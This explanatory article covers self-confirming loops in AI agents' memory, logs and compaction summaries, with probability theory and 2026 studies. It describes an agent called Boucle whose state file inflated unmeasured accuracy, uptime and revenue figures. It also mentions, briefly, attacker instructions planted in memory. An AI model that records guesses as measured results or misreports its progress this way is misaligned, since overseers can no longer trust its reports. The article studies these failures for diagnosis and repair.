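# Self-confirming feedback loops in AI agents' memory, logs and context

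## What an agent writes down and reads back

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model, carries out the actions the model picks (such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file) and gives the results back to the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything the agent will need later has to be stored as text. On a long job, the agent writes much of that text itself, including notes, summaries, plans and progress reports. A self-confirming loop is a fault in which the agent writes down a guess, later reads it back as fact, and records it again in firmer words, although nobody has observed anything new.

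In early 2026, an agent called Boucle, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude, started every fifteen minutes, read a state file, did some work, wrote a summary for the next round and stopped. After about a hundred rounds, an outside reviewer read the whole history and found that the state file credited the agent's memory system with "99.8% recall accuracy", along with 94.3% uptime and an 89% rate of autonomous recovery. Nobody had measured any of these figures, and the project had no test suite for recall, no uptime monitor and no recovery tracker, according to Boucle's undated post *How My AI Agent's Memory Created an Optimism Feedback Loop*. The old file also put potential revenue at 8,500 to 17,000 euros a month. The repaired file lists zero external users and zero revenue.

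The same post sketches the drift in three steps: "seems to work well" becomes "high reliability", which becomes "99.8% accuracy". That is a reconstruction after the fact. The post does not quote three successive log entries, so the sketch illustrates how such a figure could arise and cannot establish that this one arose in exactly those steps. Other entries drifted too. In Boucle's *217 Loops Later* the agent had recorded a README file as a complete commercial product, and a hundred rounds as 1,500 hours of activity when the true figure was closer to 25. (The correction looks rough as well. The post counts 217 rounds in eight days, or one every 53 minutes, and a hundred of those take nearly 90 hours. Neither number is anywhere near 1,500.)

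All of this comes from a self-published field report, and it is unclear who wrote it. One post is in the voice of a person who runs the agent and another is in the voice of the agent. The project's website lists Boucle as the author of its blog, with a human named Thomas approving anything that has consequences outside the project. The system that inflated the records may well be the main source for the account of that inflation. On 1 March 2026, its second day, Boucle published *Technical Maturity* (2026), a record from the time that calls the agent's framework production-ready and cites 74 passing tests as support. The 99.8% figure does not appear there. A few of the tests exercise the recall function, but such tests show that code behaves as intended on a handful of prepared inputs and don't yield an accuracy rate. The case is best read as a clear illustration of a mechanism, and its exact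 numbers rest on the author's word.

### The cycle and its records

Agents differ a good deal in design, but nearly all repeat the same cycle: read, decide, act, observe, write. Boucle's *How to Run Claude Code as an Autonomous Agent* lists the minimum as a script that calls the model with a prompt, a state file that the agent reads and writes, and a scheduler that runs the script again.

Agents keep notes, despite what happened to Boucle's, because they do badly without them. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant with no memory that rediscovers the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. It also cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which agents with active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents with only a long stretch of raw history to work from completed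 roughly 45%.

An agent reads back text from several places. The most immediate is the context window, which is everything the model can read at one step: its instructions, its own earlier output and the results its tools returned. Sentences the model wrote earlier and sentences a test program printed both appear there as text.

When an agent's context window fills up, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a version that starts by default at 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model summarises its own transcript, and the software drops every message before the summary. The default instruction is to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not tell the model to separate what a tool reported from what the model concluded,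 so the summary may mix the two. OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item, so a reviewer cannot simply open the summary and read it. A harness (the program that runs the model and its tools) can also clear the window entirely and start a fresh agent from a handoff file. In a post on harness design for long-running applications, Anthropic notes that this gives the new agent a clean slate but makes it depend on the file for everything it knows about the work so far.

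A memory store lies outside the model, in files or a database that the agent writes to and can read in later steps or tasks. When a developer turns on the feature described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the system adds an instruction, in capitals, to view the memory directory before doing anything else. It also tells the agent to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works and to assume that anything unrecorded may be lost. This is sensible advice for surviving an interruption, but it also means that the agent's earlier thoughts are among the first things it reads in every new session.

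Workspace records are the notes, plans, to-do lists, code and reports that an agent leaves among its working files. For software projects, Anthropic recommends keeping a progress log and a feature checklist, and marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end test. Agents also produce many such records unasked. Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard*, which displays the files that a group of agents wrote during a research study, includes two that no researcher requested, a 13,000-word analysis of an online platform and a 44,000-byte essay on agent cognition.

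An agent that runs tests or experiments should also keep a log of the settings and result of each run. Du describes a scientific agent's memory as a ledger of hypotheses and evidence, and remarks that most current systems handle degrees of confidence poorly or not at all. Boucle's state file contained results, but there was no log of runs that could have produced them.

The decision trace underlies all of these. It is the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote as reasoning, did and observed. The agent rarely rereads the whole trace. More often it reads an abstraction, a rule or summary that it has drawn from the trace and stored. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, which leaves three entries in the trace. The agent may condense them into the rule that this user prefers day before month. The rule is easier to use than the entries,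 but a reader who sees only the rule cannot tell whether it is based on three corrections or none.

### The cycle in two equations

Du writes the cycle as a pair of update rules:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\bigl(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\bigr) \qquad (1)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t) \qquad (2)$$

In equation (1), the agent's action at step *t* depends on the new input *x*, whatever the reading procedure *R* retrieves from memory *M* for that input, and the agent's current goals *g*. The policy π, which turns these into an action, is the language model together with its prompt. In equation (2), the next state of memory depends on the old memory, the input, the action just taken, the feedback *o* from the environment, and a reward-like signal *r*, such as a score for the work. The procedure *U* writes to memory. In a well-designed system, it not only appends new entries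 but also summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces one such procedure, called "dreaming", which runs on a schedule, reviews past sessions and revises the stored memories.

Together, the two equations show that old memory affects new memory in two ways. It is the first argument of *U*, and it also enters *U* through the action, which the retrieved memory helped to choose. Du calls this a feedback loop, in which a single bad write can corrupt the store for many steps.

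Outside information can enter only through *x*, *o* and *r*, and none of them is guaranteed to carry any. Boucle's main input *x* in each round was the summary from the round before. The feedback *o* depends on what the agent does, so an agent that never runs a recall test gets no feedback about recall. The score *r* often comes from the agent itself or a closely related model. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) points out that once a stored score affects which memories the agent selects, trusts or imitates, it works like a reward, whether or not anyone intended it to. For the claim of 99.8% accuracy, then, every argument of *U* either carried no information about recall or contained the agent's own words.

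Du compares memory here to a belief state, which in decision theory is an agent's internal summary of a world it cannot fully see. A classical agent updates its belief state by a fixed rule of probability after each observation. A language-model agent instead rewrites prose, and nothing in equation (2) requires the agent to give an observation more weight than a confidently worded old sentence.

### What makes a loop self-confirming

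Feedback between memory and action is present in every agent with a memory, and most of it is harmless or useful, so the definition has to be narrower than that. Let a belief be any statement that an agent repeats as true or acts on, with no assumption about what goes on inside the model. A self-confirming loop then exists when three conditions hold together:

1. The belief affects what the agent records.
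2. The agent later reads the record as support for the belief.
3. No independent check intervenes.

Boucle's state file meets all three conditions, according to Boucle's account in *6 Patterns That Stopped My Autonomous Agent From Drifting*. Optimism in earlier summaries influenced each new one. By the hundredth round, the agent was citing numbers it had invented as established facts. Nobody compared the file with raw data until the reviewer did.

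A belief can also shape the records without any exaggeration. Du gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a software interface always returns errors with a certain parameter. The agent stops making that call, so its logs from then on contain no successful ones. Every entry may be accurate, but the belief has limited what the agent observes. If the agent then takes the absence of successes as confirmation, it is in a loop, as Boucle was. Such errors can also carry over from one task to the next, as Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute notes in its summary of a study of agents that follow stored examples.

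The third condition matters most, and it is easy to misjudge in either direction. An independent check must track the truth, its errors must not be correlated with the agent's, and the loop must use its results. In *Memory Reward Inflation*, the agent or a related model grades each stored episode, which also gets a second score from retrieved evidence, the result of executing code, or a test of properties that must always hold. The researchers use the second score only for auditing, so the agent keeps learning from its own grades even though a good check exists.

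Several other situations can look like a self-confirming loop. An agent that repeats a failed command gets a new error message each time and has no record that the command works. With stale memory, the record was right when the agent wrote it, but the world has since changed, as when an assistant posts a birthday card to an old address. *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of notes on Anthropic's product, warns that instructions an attacker hides in a web page may get into the memory store, where later sessions will read them as trusted memory. In that case the false statement came from the attacker, not the agent. Training a model on its own output changes the model's weights, whereas self-confirming loops leave the weights unchanged and run through text that a reviewer can read and delete. A belief may also persist because it is true and new observations keep supporting it.

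A self-confirming loop can carry a true belief. If someone had tested Boucle's memory and measured 99.8%, the earlier entries would still have been worthless as evidence. A loop is defined by where a belief's support comes from, whether or not the belief is true. Other faults, such as a stale address or a planted instruction, also become loops as soon as the agent writes its own notes based on them and cites those notes as support.

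### The reviewer's task

Someone who suspects a loop needs to find the claim, trace it to its evidence, test whether it affects what the agent does, and repair the records. Tracing the claim means following it back to a root observation, which is the first entry in the chain that records something from outside the agent, or showing that there is none.

Boucle's reviewer, another instance of Claude, did the first two. It found the figures and established that they were not based on any measurement. Boucle then did the fourth, replacing the prose of the state file with short fields for users, revenue, stars and tests. The reports do not describe anyone doing the third, which limits what one can learn from the case. After more than 220 rounds the agent still had no users and no revenue, though it had stopped claiming otherwise. Perhaps the invented numbers had kept it from looking for users,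 or perhaps it would have gone on tidying its own code without them. Boucle saves each round to a version-control history, so a reviewer could still restore an old state file, remove only the line about recall, restart the agent and see whether its decisions change.

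## Why an agent's own output is not evidence

By its hundredth round, Boucle had a state file full of impressive figures and a long run of similar earlier summaries. An agent that reads these may well take their agreement as support. Probability theory gives a fairly exact rule for whether it should, based on how much a belief ought to change when an agent reads something it wrote itself.

### The prize and the frog

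*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives about the simplest example of how an agent can fool itself. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances either way. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of these rounds, which include the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

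Write θ for the number of the box with the prize and *a* for the box that someone opens. Then

$$P(\theta=1)=P(\theta=2)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(a\mid\theta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\theta\\ 0 & \text{if } a\neq\theta\end{cases} \qquad (3)$$

As a spectator the model does well. Suppose the expert opens box 1. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12}=1 \qquad (4)$$

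This is correct, because the expert's choice carries the expert's knowledge.

Now suppose an agent uses the same model to act, without being told where the prize is. The model gives even odds on which box the expert would open, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. If it then interprets its own choice as it would the expert's, equation (4) applies unchanged, and the agent becomes certain that the prize is in box 1 before looking inside. If it had picked box 2, it would be just as certain of box 2. In every round the model learned from, the opened box held the prize, and nobody had opened it on a guess.

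The error is to treat something the agent did as something it found out. Statisticians distinguish the two as intervening and conditioning. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Someone who notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes can infer something about the season, and so about the rain, by conditioning on the running time. If they switch the sprinkler on for ten minutes themselves, they are intervening, and they learn nothing about the season because it did not affect their choice. In a diagram of causes, intervening deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler.

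For the boxes, it deletes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice. The agent picks box 1 with some probability *q*, and since it doesn't know where the prize is, *q* is the same in both arrangements. With do(*a*) as the notation for an action that the agent sets itself,

$$P(\theta=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\frac{q\cdot\frac12}{q\cdot\frac12+q\cdot\frac12}=\tfrac12 \qquad (5)$$

So the agent should still give the prize a one-in-two chance. What changes its mind is the outcome *o*, which it sees once the box is open:

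$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a) \qquad (6)$$

The formulas differ only in the factor for the choice, which intervening drops. Both keep the factor for the outcome. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". If a frog comes out of box 1, the agent that intervened learns that the prize is in box 2. The agent that conditioned had given the frog a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule would require it to divide zero by zero, which is undefined.

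Even in less extreme cases, experience may not correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues test this with five slot machines, or arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%, and an agent imitates the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best. In one run, an agent that treated its own choices as evidence of which arm was best pulled arm 3 nineteen times, though it paid out only five times. The agent never tried arm 1, which was the best.

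Each time the agent mistakes its own pull of arm 3 for the expert's, the odds that arm 3 rather than arm 1 is the best arm rise by a factor of 6 (0.6/0.1). If the pull pays nothing, the odds then fall by a factor of 3, so a failed pull still doubles the odds in favour of arm 3. Over the whole run, the payouts alone favour arm 1 by nearly 20,000 to 1, but also counting the agent's nineteen pulls as the expert's shifts the odds to about 31 billion to 1 in favour of arm 3.

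Of the other two runs of this kind, one found the best arm and one spent most of its rounds on arm 2. In all three runs where the agent treated its pulls as interventions, it chose arm 1 in eight or nine of the last ten rounds. These six short runs only illustrate the point, and the algebra doesn't depend on them.

### From boxes to text

Ortega and colleagues argue that a language model reading its context window should treat the words it generated as interventions and the words it received as observations. The usual architecture doesn't make that distinction, so a model makes it only if it learned to in training. The hidden θ is now whatever the human writers of the training text knew and the model cannot see. People who write "99.8% recall accuracy" have usually measured something, so a model that has learned this pattern has some reason to expect a measurement behind the figure. That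 expectation misleads the model when it generated the figure itself.

The paper's remedy is to train the agent alongside an expert who knows θ and reveals, at every step, what they would have done. The agent's score depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, regardless of which action the agent took. Recordings of experts are not enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after a move the expert never made.

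According to Ortega and colleagues, the delusion needs a hidden common cause, something the agent can't see that shaped both the expert's actions and their results. Without one, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The delusion also shrinks when observations reveal the task. If the boxes were glass, the agent would know where the prize was, and its own choice would add no information. Ortega and colleagues think many practical domains come close to this condition. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that sees informative test output after each change should be at less risk than one that spends a week writing strategy memos.

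The paper covers only models that purely imitate, and it does not measure any deployed system. Developers also train today's agents with rewards, and the standard formulas of reinforcement learning already treat actions as the right-hand side of equation (6) does. Experiments are needed to show whether this training stops a model from reading too much into its own output.

An agent's action can also justify a belief if the action causes what the agent believes. If opening a box put the prize there, the agent would be justified in being certain of the prize's location after choosing. Similarly, an agent that has just created a file may conclude that the file exists, at least if the command succeeded.

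A harder objection is that an agent's memory may contain notes from a session that knew more than the one reading them. Suppose yesterday's session called an endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) thirty times, got an error each time and wrote "do not use". Compaction then removed everything except that line. Today's session is in the spectator's position and yesterday's is in the expert's, so today's session should treat the note as evidence. If agents disregarded everything they had written, they would lose good information. But a note can only pass on observations its writer had, so a note that records a guess adds no evidence.

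### One observation counted four times

Even a note based on a real observation can mislead an agent that counts it more than once. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of a hypothesis are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Take a constructed example. An agent gives even odds that its bug fix works. It runs a test that is three times as likely to pass if the fix works, and the test passes. The odds are now 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The agent records the pass in its notes, repeats it in a summary and repeats it again in a handoff file. A later session reads the test log and the three notes, and treats each as a new observation:

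$$1\times3\times3\times3\times3=81,\qquad \frac{81}{82}\approx0.988 \qquad (7)$$

The correct calculation gives the notes a likelihood ratio of 1. Once the agent had seen the test pass, it was going to write those notes whether or not the fix really worked. With *H* for the hypothesis that it works,

$$\frac{P(\text{pass, notes}\mid H)}{P(\text{pass, notes}\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid H)}{P(\text{pass}\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(\text{notes}\mid \text{pass},H)}{P(\text{notes}\mid \text{pass},\neg H)}=3\times1 \qquad (8)$$

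A probability of 0.988 would be correct for an agent that had run four independent tests and seen all four pass. Its files could look much the same, with four entries reporting success, so a reviewer has to count root observations, not entries. In the situation described, the fix fails for one in four agents, but every agent puts the chance of failure at one in 82. With ten notes instead of three, each agent would put the odds that its fix works at 177,147 to 1, and the fix would still fail in a quarter of the cases.

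If the test log is lost and only the agent's note of success survives, the note can be counted once in place of the test, but it is weaker evidence if the agent might have written it anyway. Suppose the test passes 75% of the time when the fix works and 25% of the time when it doesn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which is the most the note can have. If the agent records success after every pass and also after half of the failures, on the theory that the test was flaky, the note's likelihood ratio is 0.875/0.625, or 1.4. If it records success after every failure too, the ratio is 1 and the note is no evidence that the fix works.

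### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

A self-confirming loop can sustain a false belief even when every record is accurate and the agent counts each one only once. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes games in which each player does the best they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but can be wrong about moves that nobody makes. The players may repeat the game indefinitely and never see anything that contradicts their beliefs. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen without an opponent, by applying the idea to recurring decision problems in which the true model stays unknown.

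Whether a false belief gets corrected depends on the behaviour it leads to. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) explains that a government that wrongly expects a policy to do good adopts it, sees the results and eventually drops it, while one that wrongly expects harm never adopts the policy and so never sees its results. In one of the paper's examples, a policy maker gains 2 points from low unemployment and 1 from low inflation. Unemployment will be low whatever happens to inflation, so low inflation would earn 3 points. But the policy maker believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, expects only 1 point from it, and therefore chooses high inflation, which earns 2. (The paper prints the payoff from high inflation as 1, apparently by mistake, since its own numbers add up to 2.) Unemployment then stays low year after year, as the policy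 maker predicted.

A little initial pessimism can keep an agent from ever trying a better option. Fudenberg and Levine simulate a choice between a familiar option with a known payoff of zero and a new one that either gains or loses a point each time. In one case, the new option succeeds 75% of the time, but the agent starts about as pessimistic as someone with no prior opinion would be after two failures. It never tries the new option, even if it is fairly patient and values each round at 90% of the one before. If its pessimism is closer to that of someone who has seen one success and two failures, the patient agent does experiment. With a new option that succeeds 60% of the time, it spends about half its time on the better choice, with later rounds given less weight. An agent that values each round at only half of the one before never tries the new option.

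Du's example of the agent that stopped making a certain API call has this structure, and a hypothetical version with numbers shows how slowly the correction may come. An agent believes that endpoint B is broken, so it sends its requests to endpoint A and tries B in only 5% of its decisions. B actually works 90% of the time. Each decision therefore has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 chance of producing a result that contradicts the belief, and the first such result takes about 22 decisions on average. After 22 decisions there is still a 36% chance that the agent has seen no contrary result, and it takes 66 decisions to bring that chance below 5%. If the agent tries B only 1% of the time, the average wait is 111 decisions, and if it never tries B, it never gets a contrary result.

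Suppose an agent believes that tool B is broken, so it calls only tool A. Its log fills up with successful calls to A. These successes are equally likely whether or not B works, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and even a thousand of them are no evidence about B. If the agent called B just once, a success would refute the belief, and an error would favour it by 10 to 1, because a broken B always fails and a working B fails one time in ten.

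Better reasoning does not always free an agent from a self-confirming loop. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, updates by Bayes' rule without error and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any course of action that a computer could follow, even a foolish one, they construct starting beliefs, called a dogmatic prior, that make AIXI keep following it.

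The construction gives most of the weight to a hypothesis on which the world behaves normally while the agent stays on course, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure. While the agent stays on course, this hypothesis predicts the same observations as the agent's ordinary beliefs, so no observation can lower its weight. That weight stays at 1/(1+ε), where ε is a small number chosen in advance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε, so the agent stays on course as long as it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so. With ε at 0.01, the hypothesis has a weight of 99%, and the agent will stay on any course that it expects to yield more than a hundredth of the maximum reward. In one application, AIXI has to predict a string of binary digits and gets only every third one right, which is worse than guessing.

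Leike and Hutter regard such a prior as unnatural, and the theorem doesn't cover every setting. But an AI agent can acquire something like that prior from one line in a notes file. A warning such as "never call B, it corrupts the database" makes the agent expect serious damage from the only action that could test the warning. Making the agent explore more than it would choose to could test it, but the warning may be true, and the exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A reviewer can often avoid this risk by calling B on a copy of the database.

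### Wrong conclusions from both options

Even an agent that regularly tries every option can go wrong if its model of the world leaves out the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, set out a general theory of such agents, in which each one settles on whichever of its available beliefs best fits the data that its own actions generate. Actions it never takes don't affect the fit, so the data don't constrain its beliefs about them. If the agent's model includes the truth, the theory reduces to standard concepts such as self-confirming equilibrium. Otherwise, the agent can be wrong even about actions it takes all the time.

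Their example, based on a story told by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. In the model, a student's two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, and the instructor has no effect on either. But the instructor assumes that the second performance will equal the first, plus the effect of praise or criticism, plus noise. Suppose the instructor criticises everything below the mean and praises the rest. The criticised performances average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and the ones that follow average out at the mean, so criticism appears to raise performance by 0.8 standard deviations. Praise appears to lower it by the same amount. The instructor responds by criticising some good work too. The only restraint in the model is the damage to the instructor's reputation from misjudging work, and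 as that damage approaches zero, the instructor ends up criticising everyone.

The instructor has plenty of accurate data on both praise and criticism but doesn't consider that an unusual performance may be partly luck. Esponda and Pouzo note that an instructor who allowed for luck would learn that neither praise nor criticism matters. Suppose an agent similarly rewrites its prompt after every bad run and leaves it alone after good ones. If the scores are mostly luck, the runs after a rewrite will tend to be better than the runs before it, and the agent will credit the rewrites in its notes. Rewriting at random would remove this pattern, because a rewrite would be as likely after a good run as after a bad one.

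### Two questions for any record

When a record seems to support a belief, a reviewer can ask whether the belief caused the record, and whether the record could have been different if the belief were false. The table applies both questions to invented records about endpoint B.

| Record | Did the belief cause it? | Could it have come out otherwise? | Support for "B is broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B still down", copied from an earlier note | Yes | No | None |
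| Twenty successful calls to A | Yes, since the agent was avoiding B | Yes, but not because of anything about B | None |
| An error from a call that the agent made to check B | It caused the call, but not the error | Yes | 10 to 1 |
| An error from a scheduled check that uses an expired password | No | No, it fails even if B works | None |

The answer to the second question determines how much a record is worth as evidence. The question about the cause is still useful because it is usually quicker to answer and shows a reviewer where to look. The error in the third row is evidence even though the agent only made the call because it suspected B. The error in the last row is worthless as evidence, although the belief did not cause it, and so is the result of any experiment that could not fail. In the instructor's case, a reviewer has to ask the second question about the whole pattern of results.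 Any one student could have done better or worse the next time, but the average improvement after criticism would appear even if criticism had no effect.

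## How a loop forms within one context window

A loop can form in a single run, without a memory store or a hundred rounds, while most of what the agent has read is still in its context window. The sentence that starts it is often a reasonable guess.

In a constructed example, an agent has to find out why a nightly import loses rows. At step 4 it writes that the date parser may be dropping them, and that sentence becomes part of the text the model continues. At step 9 the agent plans to rewrite the parser and then deal with any dates that still fail. At step 15 it runs the new parser on the latest file and finds 40 rows missing, compared with 52 the night before. The number fell because the latest file is smaller, but the agent notes that the rewrite helped. Soon afterwards the context window fills up, and compaction leaves a summary that begins "Root cause: date parser. Fix partly working."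 The summary drops the word "may" and doesn't mention that the agent never checked whether the parser was losing rows. From then on, the agent attributes every missing row to an unusual date. It could have settled the question at step 5 by counting the rows that enter and leave the parser.

The step where a real run goes wrong can look just as harmless. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success at each step by letting it continue from there many times. One coding agent was working on a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5, nine of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, the agent wrote that a component named GridSpec must handle the spacing, and searched for it. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded, although the search changed nothing. Three AI judges that read the trace put the mistake at step 17,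 where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full.

Once a plan depends on the guess, dropping the guess takes more work. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players' scores, the loser's career and the referee. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, which does not fit the clues. It argued for that answer more strongly in later steps and finished with the clues still unresolved. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents on long tasks tend to reuse early assumptions and treat intermediate results as confirmation rather than as reasons to recheck those assumptions.

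*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) measured how closely agents kept to the usual sequence of tool calls. Successful and failed runs did not differ significantly a tenth, a quarter or half of the way through. The paper takes this as evidence that agents can fail through gradual drift rather than a single mistake. But tool calls are a poor guide to an agent's beliefs. The Matplotlib agent's search, for example, would hardly have stood out by this measure.

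Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), which examines 727 runs containing errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Partial recovery was no better, at 18.0%. (Easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, so the gap is not all due to recovery.)

### Errors in the history

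A long run could also fail because small risks add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a flawless run falls to about half after 69 steps. In a self-confirming loop, by contrast, an earlier mistake makes the next one more likely. The idea goes back to 2023 work by Zhang and colleagues on how hallucinations snowball.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects with a simple task. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous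 total, even if that total was wrong.

Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Length affected larger models much less, and those with over 200 billion parameters were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a history full of errors with another error.

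The effect disappeared in this experiment when Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. A model doing a sum can ignore its old answers because the numbers it needs are still in the window, but an agent that has only its own summary of a test has no other record to consult.

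Serval (2026) produced something close to a minimal loop in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. A small model, Qwen3-8B without thinking mode, processed a long series of records and numbered each one. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed a single number in the model's own history, at around step 100, to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still ten too high about twenty steps later, although the correct numbers from just before the change were still in its context window. When Serval put the true count in front of each new message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

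Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of newer models in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these solutions, and asked for a new one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
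|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost little here, and on another set GPT-5 did slightly better with one wrong draft than with none. (The paper prints the same three figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so one row may be a copying error.) Most models did not regain their accuracy even when told that the draft was wrong. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than their solutions from scratch were.

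Wrong text lowered Qwen3's performance in this test but not in the running-sum task. A likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues made the models read an entire argument, whereas Sinha and colleagues left only bare answers in the history, which the models ignored. Agents' notes usually contain arguments, as Cheng and colleagues' drafts did. Those drafts came largely from other models, so the results concern the effect of wrong text in general more than a model's reliance on its own text.

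Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that reasoning models, while far more accurate, still become less reliable after their own earlier mistakes. A hard problem would also produce that pattern, by causing both the early and the late errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that errors in the context can mislead models that were confident at first, but its results vary by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly still solved the problems it had solved reliably without errors in its context (a rank correlation of 0.73), while GPT-4.1's results with and without errors were hardly related (0.13).

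In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), keeping GPT-4o mini's own replies in the conversation lowered its final success rate from 0.896 to 0.688. The drop for Llama 4 Scout was half as large and not statistically significant.

Most of these tests leave out the environment that a working agent acts in. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from altered histories alone. In a real environment, for example, test output can correct a coding agent's notes, but a wrong edit stays on the disk even if someone deletes the note about it.

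### What a summary leaves out

An agent that still has its full history can in principle go back to the step where it qualified a claim with "may". After compaction it can't, unless the summary kept the word. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. To follow those prompts, the model writing the summary has to add its own reasoning.

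The two researchers then checked 26,881 entries from 667 summaries, using a model to judge whether each entry had a source in a tool's output or in the previous summary. Only 3.4% of the exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, had no source. The share was 21.0% for decisions, 67.7% for open to-dos and 86.1% for pending user requests. These are upper limits, since the judge tended to call supported entries unsupported. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a to-do to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

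In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced back, the agent failed by acting on a specific summary entry. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and tool outputs contradicted another three. Successful runs may also have acted on unsupported entries, so this count alone doesn't show that the entries caused the failures. When a filter removed such entries, agents solved more tasks in all three of their attempts, which is stronger evidence.

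In the study, only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% appeared three summaries later. Each new summary still contained about four unsupported items because the model kept writing new ones.

A model can drop expressions of doubt when it rewords a text, even if nobody asks it to shorten the text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and then paraphrase their own output, for five rounds in all. A second model compared each version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

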